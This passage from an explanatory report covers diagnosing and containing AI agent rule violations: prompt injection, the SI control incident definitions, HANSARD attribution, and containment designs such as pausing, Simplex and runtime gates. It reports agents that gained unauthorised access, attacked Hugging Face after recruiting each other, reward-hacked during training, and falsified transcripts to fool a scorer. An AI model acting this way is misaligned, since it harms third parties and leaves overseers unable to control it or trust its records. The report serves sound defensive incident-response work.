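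Investigators can easily overrate this clue. A planted instruction may require only one attempt, after which a subverted agent returns to its task. The refusal can also change the agent's behaviour. When AttriGuard blocks a call, it sends the agent a warning about injection and an instruction to continue with the user's task, which could make a subverted agent look harmless afterwards.

There seems to be no published error rate for telling flawed components from subverted ones by how they behave after a refusal. A benchmark in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) comes close in some respects. It counts an agent's attempt to change data in an app the agent was not given, even if the app refused. It also counts an injected action that the agent carried out and later reversed, so the reversal doesn't remove the evidence that the agent followed the instruction.

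Like repeated alarms, these clues add up only if they are independent. An action that serves an outsider usually fits the task badly as well, so an investigator may learn little more from finding both clues than from finding one.

### HANSARD and graded attribution

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose sorting evidence into four grades and limiting what investigators may claim from each. In a multi-agent system, the agents under suspicion may have produced the records themselves. The researchers would therefore record model calls, tool calls, messages, memory changes and delegated tasks outside the agents' control, and number the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence.

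| Grade | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that nobody altered it or left out entries | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that show an effect, with the uncertainty stated | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent records from other organisations | Which person or organisation the finding names |

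Under this scheme, the 56-point difference would support a claim of causation only if the company had set up sealed recording before the incident. Otherwise it would remain a hypothesis, no matter how many replays the investigator ran. That rule seems strict for a company that only wants to decide which page to block, but it makes more sense if someone might lose a job or face a lawsuit.

HANSARD also has three indicators that a system can compute while the agents are working:

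- a gap in the numbered record
- an agent saving untrusted content to its memory without a recorded check
- a pending action that could have come through any of several interchangeable agents

Sardianos and colleagues say that these indicators should trigger review, not decide blame. An alarm might hold an action until a person approves it, or isolate a piece of memory. The third indicator, for example, cannot settle blame on its own because companies often run duplicate agents for reliability, and from the structure alone these look the same as agents arranged to hide who was responsible.

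Sardianos and colleagues call that kind of concealment "attribution laundering". Suppose either of two agents can send out the company's code, and the code leaks in 90% of replays. Without one of them, the other usually takes over and the code still leaks in 88%. Without both, it never leaks. Testing each agent alone makes both look nearly irrelevant. HANSARD measures the discrepancy with a "synergy residual":

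ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all agents

Here ρ is (90 − 2 − 2)/90, or about 0.96, which means the harm came from the combination. If the agents worked in sequence and removing either one stopped every leak, ρ would be (90 − 90 − 90)/90, or −1.

Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system". They have no error rates for the indicators, have not calibrated ρ and don't know whether companies could afford so much recording. They also leave open when a replay is valid. For rented models that may change without notice, they recommend withholding the E2 grade instead of reporting a meaningless margin of error.

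### When a flaw and an attack are both present

A successful injection usually exploits a flaw, so an investigator who finds either an injection or a flaw should still look for the other. In the library example, suppose the company retrains the model to distrust commands in web pages, and the violation rate with the page present falls from 60% to 4%. Removing the page had the same effect. Each change lowers the rate by 56 percentage points, but the reductions overlap, so they can't be added together.

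The Shapley value is one way to divide the responsibility. It averages the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could be added. If neither the page nor the model's weakness has any effect alone, each gets 28 points. Shah tested an estimate of this value on an artificial case in which two steps both had to go wrong, and it gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. The calculation describes how the causes worked together, and it would give the same answer if whoever wrote the page had made an honest mistake.

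The classification may therefore depend on facts outside the agent. Its weights, log and results in all 100 replays could be identical whether the page was a trap or a guide written in good faith.

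## What if an AI agent breaks the rules without being told to?

An AI agent can break a rule while doing its assigned task well, with no adversary and no ordinary malfunction, because the rule prevents it from getting the result it is working towards. In that case, investigators who remove a suspect page or compare the model with a clean copy may find nothing, because nobody planted a page or altered the weights.

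OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a small example from training. OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the site gave the agent no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained access that OpenAI had not meant to give it, and changed the time. It then received a reward, the score that training uses to make a behaviour more likely.

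This agent understood its task, noticed that the usual method was blocked, and still delivered the result. Nobody had subverted it. It was flawed only in the sense that OpenAI had rewarded it for exceeding its limits, despite wanting an agent that stayed within them. The coding agent that looked for a blocked library on another host is a milder example of the same behavior.

### What counts as a control incident

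On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which gives the serious cases a name. The document is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

A recent executive order directed US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" therefore doesn't have to be more intelligent than a person.

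National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the new definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, so actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

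Applied to a coding agent, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Event | Who directed the action | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A planted bug report leads the agent to send out company code | An adversary | Not a control incident |
| A deliberate backdoor makes the agent sabotage the code | An adversary | Not a control incident |
| The agent invents a host address and the wrapper blocks the request | Nobody | Probably too minor to count |
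| The agent tries to get into another company's server, and the wrapper blocks it | Nobody | Near-miss |
| The agent gets into that server | Nobody | Control incident |

The definition also covers agents that aren't pursuing a goal. An agent that misreads a file name and deletes a protected database, for example, has taken a significant action that nobody directed. Control incidents can therefore include malfunctions as well as the competent rule-breaking in OpenAI's example, and an investigator can't tell from the label alone which of the two happened.

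The definition also covers implicit policies. Suppose an agent decides on its own to publish the company's code on github.com, a site on its allowlist. This breaks no written network rule but almost certainly violates an implicit policy.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's system. The agencies' examples also include unauthorised payments, unauthorised control of machinery and messages to outsiders. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports a possible case of such a message, a fabricated tip that Anthropic disclosed one of its models had sent to the police in Philadelphia.

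### What caused the Hugging Face breach?

The best-documented control incident, the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happened three months before the definition existed. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but many used the message board described earlier.

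OpenAI investigated the breach and invited outsiders to investigate it too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

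OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The evidence for each contribution comes from different places:

| Contribution | Main finding | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Test setup | Some tasks had no permitted solution | OpenAI, the benchmark's creators, and Wijk and colleagues |
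| Model | Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task | Wijk and colleagues, from transcripts OpenAI supplied |
| Training | Rewards had reinforced cheating and unauthorised probing | OpenAI only |
| Operator's instructions | OpenAI told agents to use only the specified weakness | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages between agents | Agents recruited each other and assigned work | OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues |

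#### The test setup

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's tests no model has ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks led agents to join the board, though it doesn't come from an experiment. Agents with unsolved tasks probably also worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same budget.

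The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. If they are right, more tasks are impossible than the 198 left unsolved, so models must have passed some impossible ones, perhaps by cheating.

The agents also acted on a mistaken belief about the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, they had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to learn how to defeat it.

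OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. This difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents that want answers but would do little about agents that already have them and want to make them look legitimate.

#### The model

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for abilities including persistence and working with other agents. Most of the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, running with their cyber safeguards off. The behaviour therefore appeared in more than one model, although the research model did most of the damage.

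Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began in earnest, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also treated helping the other agents as worthwhile. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent in the same situation that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. The setup therefore did not make participation inevitable.

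#### The training

OpenAI searched its past training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Unauthorised probing of the training environment also increased. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

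OpenAI thinks the communication developed from legitimate training in which agents use an official tool to work together. It also admits that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish clever solutions from forbidden ones during training.

These findings make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the combination as rare, though the scale of the result was unusual. More than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

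#### The instructions

OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the task. The agents knew the rule, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the breach.

More general instructions may still have a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model. It had stopped running the main research model on July 25, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it.

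Agents also gave each other instructions. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. OpenAI had trained the main model to cooperate with other agents, so its copies may have treated these requests as legitimate orders.

It is unclear whether another agent counts as an adversarial source under the agencies' definition. If it does, most of the 700 agents were following instructions, and only the few that started the attack acted on their own. If it doesn't, all 700 took uninstructed actions. The second reading makes more sense because the definition allows for "one or more" agents and nobody outside the group directed the agents. The case would be different if an outsider had posted instructions to the board.

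### How independent are these findings?

The conclusions about training rest entirely on OpenAI's word. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July METR called for investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training. But the agreed scope of the OpenAI investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but doesn't say they checked its account of training.

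The conclusions about the agents' behaviour have better support. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of agent activity on the board.

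OpenAI still chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also asked the investigators to add a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable request, and the benchmark had contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI got to ask whether training had too.

The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. These copies tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a copy did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to make a plainly malicious and deceptive change. The investigators checked samples by hand but warn that the copies' accounts may have been too charitable to the agents.

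### Incidents at Anthropic, the UK institute and Medicare

By contrast, Anthropic mostly blamed operational failures for its three intrusions from the spring and summer of 2026, according to a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

The model that broke into a real company because it mistook the company for the simulated target in its prompt was following its instructions, but it had been given a false description of the situation. Nobody told it to attack that company, so the action might still count as uninstructed. The agencies' examples include agents that exploit a weakness introduced by human error, so the operator's mistake doesn't settle whether the action counts.

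The models' written reasoning suggests that their own contributions differed too, but it may not reflect what actually caused their behaviour. A better test would be to rerun the exercises in a sealed copy of the environment with an accurate description of the internet connection. If the attacks stopped, the false description would explain most of the behaviour. If they continued, the model or its training would explain more of it.

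In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. We can't tell from the count how much the model and the test each contributed. But Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If so, OpenAI's particular training mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though other developers may well make similar ones.

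The intrusion into the Australian government's Medicare portal shows that a victim can find out little on its own. TechRadar lists the portal among the outside systems that AI agents affected, and says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could examine its own access records, but the developer would normally hold the records of the agent's instructions and reasoning. Unless an outsider could inspect those records, a finding that nobody told the agent to break in would depend on OpenAI's word.

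### Can anyone tell in time whether an action was instructed?

Responders in the middle of an incident usually can't tell whether an agent was instructed to act as it did. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises, in Arabic, an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, in which an expert at the company argues that an agent's intent is often unknown at the time. Responders do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used.

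BeyondTrust sells products that manage identities and permissions, so it has an interest in that answer, but the objection is still a good one. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it didn't know that OpenAI's agents were responsible or what OpenAI had told them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded only later that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

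It is also harder to show that an agent acted uninstructed than to show an injection, because the investigator has to search everything the agent read rather than find one planted instruction. Suppose injection and uninstructed action are equally likely, and a search finds a planted instruction 90% of the time when there is one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of an injection is still about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55). In the Hugging Face case, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

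Nobody has to apply the definition during the emergency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the events for which operators should have shutdown policies: unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with. None of these depends on who directed the agent. The definition matters later, when the agencies ask organisations to share information about control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

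This answers the objection for the emergency response. It works less well for reporting, because sharing is voluntary and the organisation that ran the agent classifies its own incident. A developer that finds an ambiguous instruction in a web page could say the agent was following it and leave the incident out of its reports on control incidents. Researchers counting those reports would then underestimate how often agents act on their own.

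TechRadar criticises the definition for another reason. The article focuses mainly on potential victims and calls the exclusion of injection and backdoors a blind spot. A victim suffers the same damage whether or not an attacker planted the instruction. But an injection can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with its own reporting duties. A developer also needs a list that excludes hijacked agents to learn how its agents behave without outside direction.

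Some incidents will include both actions an attacker directed and actions the agent came up with itself. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction to fetch a file from a server, and the agent might break in when the server denies access. The attacker directed the request but perhaps not the break-in. Since the definition is about actions, an investigator could classify each one separately if the record shows which actions came from the planted instruction and which were the agent's own solution.

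### A training flaw or a third category?

NIST has not settled how to classify actions that an AI agent takes without being told to. Its slides, *AI Incident Response*, proposed one category for adversaries compromising an AI system and another for AI systems causing harm through misuse or failure. Uninstructed actions would fall into the second, along with ordinary malfunctions.

NIST's later plans involve two documents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency may add a part to its main incident guide for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also planned a separate document for highly capable agents that act outside their task during training and evaluation, which matches the October publication.

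The case for calling the behaviour a training flaw is that training appears to have produced it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, rewarding an agent for cheating is a non-malicious fault that developers introduce while building the system. The fault can lie dormant until an impossible task activates it. This view also keeps responsibility with the developer, because talk of agents acting on their own can obscure that a company chose the rewards, tasks and safeguards.

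But the label "flaw" can mislead the people who watch the agent. An agent pursuing a goal, unlike one that has merely invented an address, may look for a way past the wrapper, and will then leave evidence that resembles an attacker's. Some of the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, although all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers, but a monitor that relied on the same records could have been fooled too.

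An investigator would also expect different results from the replay tests described earlier. Nobody has measured these patterns across a set of known cases, so the table gives only the likely direction:

| Change in the replay | Ordinary defect | Planted instruction | Forbidden route to the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the outside content | Violation usually continues | Violation usually stops | Violation usually continues |
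| Make the task solvable within the rules | Violation may continue | Violation usually continues | Violation usually stops |
| Block the first attempt | Agent repeats it or gives up | Depends on the instruction | Agent often tries another route |

The second change is the most useful because the other two can't reliably distinguish a forbidden shortcut from both alternatives. OpenAI could also have tried it on ExploitGym, since it knew which tasks models had solved. An ordinary defect may appear only on difficult tasks, so the solvable version should be about as difficult as the original.

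A separate category is therefore useful for monitoring and investigation, even if every case turns out to be a training flaw. Operators who classify the behaviour as an ordinary defect might expect the agent to stop when the wrapper refuses a request, while those who treat it as an attack might waste days looking for an intruder.

It is still unclear whether better training can remove the behaviour. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe actions more consistently during training, but it also wants to keep the persistence that makes agents useful on long tasks. Its evidence shows that rewards accompanied the rise in cheating, but not that the rewards caused it. To test that, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without rewarding the forbidden shortcuts and give it the same impossible tasks. Its incident report describes no such experiment.

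## What should be done while the cause is unknown?

Until operators know why an AI agent broke a rule, they should limit the harm it could do and save the evidence, preferably with reversible measures. They can't wait for the investigation to finish, because it can take days and an agent can send out a company's code in seconds. Their first response therefore has to be acceptable whether the agent is sound, flawed or subverted.

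| Response | If the agent is sound | If it is flawed | If it is subverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Work continues | The defect goes on causing damage | The attacker carries on |
| Block the action | One legitimate action fails | One mistake is avoided, but it may recur | One attempt fails, but the attacker may find another route |
| Retry | An outdated rule blocks the action again | A temporary fault may clear | The attacker gets another attempt |
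| Switch to a trusted fallback | Service gets slower or simpler | The harm stops, unless the fallback has the same defect | The harm stops, unless the attacker can also reach the fallback |
| Pause | Work stops for no benefit | Further mistakes stop | The agent stops, but anyone with its passwords can still use them |
| Isolate | Work stops, along with anything that depends on it | Further mistakes stop and can't spread | The attacker loses access, but keeps any data already taken |

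Pausing an agent stops it and leaves its memory and files unchanged. Isolating it also cuts off its network connections, credentials and shared memory. Either measure has to act on the software around the model, because telling the model to stop may not be enough. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach any system. The drill should include teams of agents, because when one agent stops, another might continue its work.

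### Retrying and restarting

Retrying helps with temporary faults but gives an attacker more chances. If a network fault clears before the next attempt 80% of the time, two retries get past 96% of such faults (1 − 0.2²). But if the agent is subverted and the wrapper misses 10% of the agent's forbidden requests, two retries after a blocked request give the attacker a 19% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9²), and ten retries give a 65% chance, assuming the attempts are independent. A small fixed number of retries keeps most of the benefit and limits the risk.

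Restarting the agent clears its memory and ends its running processes. This may fix a corrupted file cache, but it may also remove a planted instruction that was only in the agent's memory. If the agent behaves well after a restart, the cause could still have been either a flaw or an attack, and the restart may have erased the evidence needed to tell which. If the instruction came from a bug report that is still open, the agent may follow it again the next time it reads the report.

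Operators can avoid most of this loss by pausing the agent and copying its memory, files and logs before they restart it. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft recommends containing the incident before investigating it, as in ordinary incident response. It also warns that privacy settings can reduce the records available to investigators, so a company has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

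Treating every violation as an attack will stop a lot of useful work, because the operator will wipe the machine, replace every password and search the network for an intruder each time a model outputs a made-up address.

### An expected-cost example

In the earlier example of a million coding agents, an agent that had set off one alarm had a 70.6% chance of being sound, a 28.5% chance of being flawed and a 0.9% chance (0.86% before rounding) of being subverted. Suppose pausing an agent does 1 unit of harm in all three cases. Letting it continue does no harm if it is sound, 2 units if it is flawed and 500 units if it is subverted.

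| Cause | Probability | Cost of continuing | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | 28.5% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Subverted | 0.86% | 500 | 4.28 |
| Total | | | 4.85 |

Continuing has an expected loss of about 4.9 units, so pausing is the better choice, even though more than two-thirds of the paused agents would be sound. This choice depends on the possibility of subversion, although its probability is below 1%. If subversion were impossible, continuing would have an expected loss of only about 0.6 units and would be the better choice.

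The loss figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on the damage being exactly 500. Pausing loses less on average as long as a subverted agent would do more than about 50 units of damage. An agent with no access to secrets and no way to send data out might do less than that, so a company that restricts its agents in advance can reasonably let more of them continue after an alarm.

The calculation also assumes that a pause prevents all the damage. If the agent has already sent out the code, a pause prevents only further damage. With these figures, pausing is still worthwhile if it prevents more than about a fifth of the expected loss.

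A less drastic response can be better than either choice. Suppose the company lets the agent keep working offline, without its credentials. If this restriction causes a loss of 0.2 units but prevents 90% of the loss from both flaws and attacks, the total expected loss is about 0.7 units (0.2 + 0.1 × 4.85), compared with 1 for a full pause.

Operators can't work out such options in the middle of an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to incidents, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance. It should show what the company can isolate without breaking its production systems and the consequences of doing nothing.

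### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers can contain a misbehaving component without first diagnosing it. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better than the simple, verified controller that backs it up. The simple controller takes over when the machine reaches a safety boundary.

In the earlier example of the heated tank, the temperature must stay below 80 °C. A trained model controls the heater to save energy, while the simple controller only turns the heater off above 70 °C and on below 60 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by 2 °C a minute and the monitor reads it every 30 seconds, so it can rise by 1 °C between readings. The water can warm by another 3 °C after the heater goes off. The simple controller therefore has to take over at 76 °C (80 − 1 − 3), and 79 °C would be too late.

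The switch depends only on the temperature, so it works equally well whether the model is flawed or subverted. It fails if an attacker can also alter the temperature reading, the switch or the simple controller. An attacker might also repeatedly push the tank to the boundary, which would be safe but keep the plant in its less efficient mode.

Turning a machine off is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may need to put down its load or move to a stable position first. The survey also argues that uncertainty about the type of fault is no reason to let high-risk work continue unchanged.

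A software agent has an equivalent fallback if four conditions hold:

- The system has a state it can safely stay in, such as the last version of the code that people reviewed.
- The switch happens before the agent does anything irreversible. Nobody can call back a stolen password.
- The fallback is simple enough to check, like a fixed script or a person following a written procedure.
- The fallback doesn't depend on whatever may have failed. A second copy of the same model could follow the same planted instruction.

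A coding agent often meets these conditions, because the company can keep the old code and wait. A customer-service agent can pass its cases to staff, at least until the queue gets too long. An agent that defends a network during an attack is harder to replace, since stopping it may leave the network exposed.

The boundary is also harder to define for software. The tank has a temperature and a known rate of heating, but no single measurement shows how close a coding agent is to doing serious harm. In practice, the switch would usually depend on the monitor detecting a policy violation, so it would be subject to the monitor's false alarms and misses.

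### Runtime assurance contracts

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes more general rules for what an agent may do after something goes wrong. Its "runtime assurance contract" lists mandatory checks, called gates, and specifies how the system may respond when one fails. The agent may act only if every applicable gate returns a pass. An unknown result counts as a failure, and good results on other measures can't make up for it.

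| What the gate found | Permitted responses |
|---|---|
| The action is outside the agent's limits | Escalate, defer or stop |
| The component is not approved for this task | Switch to another component, or stop |
| No qualified reviewer can respond in time | Defer or stop |
| An earlier failure is still unresolved | Retry, escalate or stop |

Escalating means asking a person with the necessary authority, and deferring means holding the system in a safe state. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The order fails the gate that checks for current information, so the system retries with a fresh list. A clinician must then approve the order before the agent can release it.

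Each proposed action has a retry budget. Each retry or switch to another component uses part of it, and when none is left, the system can only escalate, defer or stop. An escalated failure stands until a reviewer resolves it or takes responsibility under a recorded policy. If no reviewer responds by the deadline, the system never treats the silence as approval. An approval also lapses if the proposed action, the policy or the component changes before the action is taken. This prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless change and then making a different one.

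None of these responses requires a diagnosis. An outdated allowlist, an invented address and a planted instruction could all cause a step to fail the same gate and get the same response. The record of each step includes the gate results, the reason for the response and the number of retries left, which could help investigators later.

Zabolotnii contrasts the gates with a common alternative that adds weighted risk scores and blocks the action if the total reaches a threshold. In one vendor's example, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold is 0.6. No single warning can reach 0.6, so an action that is certain to be dangerous in one respect goes ahead if the other two scores are zero. For yes-or-no warnings, Zabolotnii proves that the score gives the same decisions as the gates only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. The proof assumes that both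 methods use the same detectors and that each warning sometimes occurs alone.

The first test used 174 constructed file changes by a coding agent, half of them violations. With the vendor's settings, the score let through 80 of the 87 violations. The gates let through seven, or none after Zabolotnii used the same cases to improve a detector. A score with a well-chosen threshold matched the gates.

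A fairer test used cases that another company's AI model had written without seeing the detectors. The gates let through 35 of 79 violations. Of the 62 violations the detectors were supposed to cover, they missed 16, or about 26%. Strict rules for responding to a failed check have no effect when the check wrongly passes.

In a further simulation of 72 attempted actions, all the contract's decisions matched the labels, but so did those of a more conventional system with the same information. No action in the simulation was deferred for lack of a reviewer. So the evidence supports the logic of the contract more than its value in real use. Zabolotnii also acknowledges that blocking actions whenever a check fails can cause harm, for example by delaying medical care.

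### What the US agencies recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a written control policy that pairs defined scenarios with responses, along with systems that carry out those responses automatically. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, but most of its response and recovery steps, which National Law Review summarises, make sense before anyone knows whether an adversary directed the actions.

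The agencies advise operators to preserve the model's weights, its environment, and the logs, including actions and tool calls that the system rejected. For a coding agent behind a wrapper, the rejected call may be the only visible sign of the violation. People should verify the key facts, and models outside the suspect model's family should cross-check them. These checks could reduce the problem the Hugging Face investigators had when copies of GPT-5.6 Sol described other agents' behaviour too charitably.

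Operators should also shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved or had the same gap in their controls. Which agents count as similar depends on the cause. A defect in the model affects every agent that runs it, while a planted bug report affects every agent that reads it, whatever model it runs. Pausing both groups could be expensive. With the costs used above, and ignoring losses from flaws, pausing an agent is worthwhile if its chance of subversion is above 0.2% (1/500).

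Another step is to revoke any credentials the agent accessed, because pausing the agent doesn't stop someone else from using a password it copied. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from a May 2026 NIST workshop that isolating one machine may not contain an agent, since it can act through many connected services. Operators should also rebuild compromised environments and remove any hidden way back in.

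Before restarting the system, operators should rebuild it from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and shutdown controls work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For instance, rewarding a model for no longer triggering a monitor might teach it to evade that monitor.

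OpenAI made such a pause in 2026, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them briefly reached the internet in September. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI added safeguards, then resumed internal use and training by reward on October 1. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Singh doesn't report when they found them or whether the safeguards would have contained a model that used them. Either way, a check before restarting covers only the weaknesses that someone has thought to test.

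### Separate guidance for attacks and malfunctions

NIST may add a Part B on misuse and malfunction to its main incident guide, SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and that the plan has no deadlines.

It makes sense for a response plan to cover attacks and malfunctions in separate parts. After an attack, responders may need to trace an intruder and warn other targets, while after a malfunction they may need to retrain the model or correct its instructions. But a responder who has only a blocked request can't tell which part applies. The two parts would work best if they began with the same steps for containment and preserving evidence, and differed only once investigators knew more. Otherwise, a wrong guess about the cause could lead responders to lose evidence in the first hour.

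NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among areas for future work. Both matter to a company that rents its model, because the company may hold the logs of the violation, but only the provider can preserve the model's weights.

### Do frequent pauses teach people to ignore alarms?

If operators pause an agent after every alarm, staff may learn to restart it without checking. In the example, 7,010 of the million agents set off an alarm in one session, and only 60 of those are subverted. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take nearly 1,200 hours. Axelsson expected this kind of effect on staff, but no one seems to have published measurements of it for people supervising AI agents. A pause has to prevent about a fifth of the expected loss to be worth its cost, so if staff restarted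 more than about 80% of the agents without checking, pausing would cost more than it saved.

Waiting for a second alarm before pausing an agent could lose more than it saves. If alarms are independent, only about 460 agents would set off an alarm in both sessions, which would cut the number of pauses by 93%. However, all 60 subverted agents would keep working for another session, and 24 of them would raise no alarm in it. If each of the 60 did its 500 units of damage in that time, the loss would be 30,000 units, compared with about 6,550 units saved on pauses.

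A better approach is to separate the automatic response from the request for human attention. After a first alarm, the software could suspend the agent's outside connections and credentials, save its state and let it keep working offline. It would call a person only if a second alarm occurred, the agent needed its access back, or the possible damage was unusually large. Grouping alarms that share a cause and promptly correcting an outdated allowlist would further reduce interruptions.

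Many agents can do little useful work offline, so each restriction would soon lead to a request to restore access, which staff might approve as carelessly as they restarted paused agents. A company could test for this by staging violations and recording how often reviewers restore access without finding the violation.
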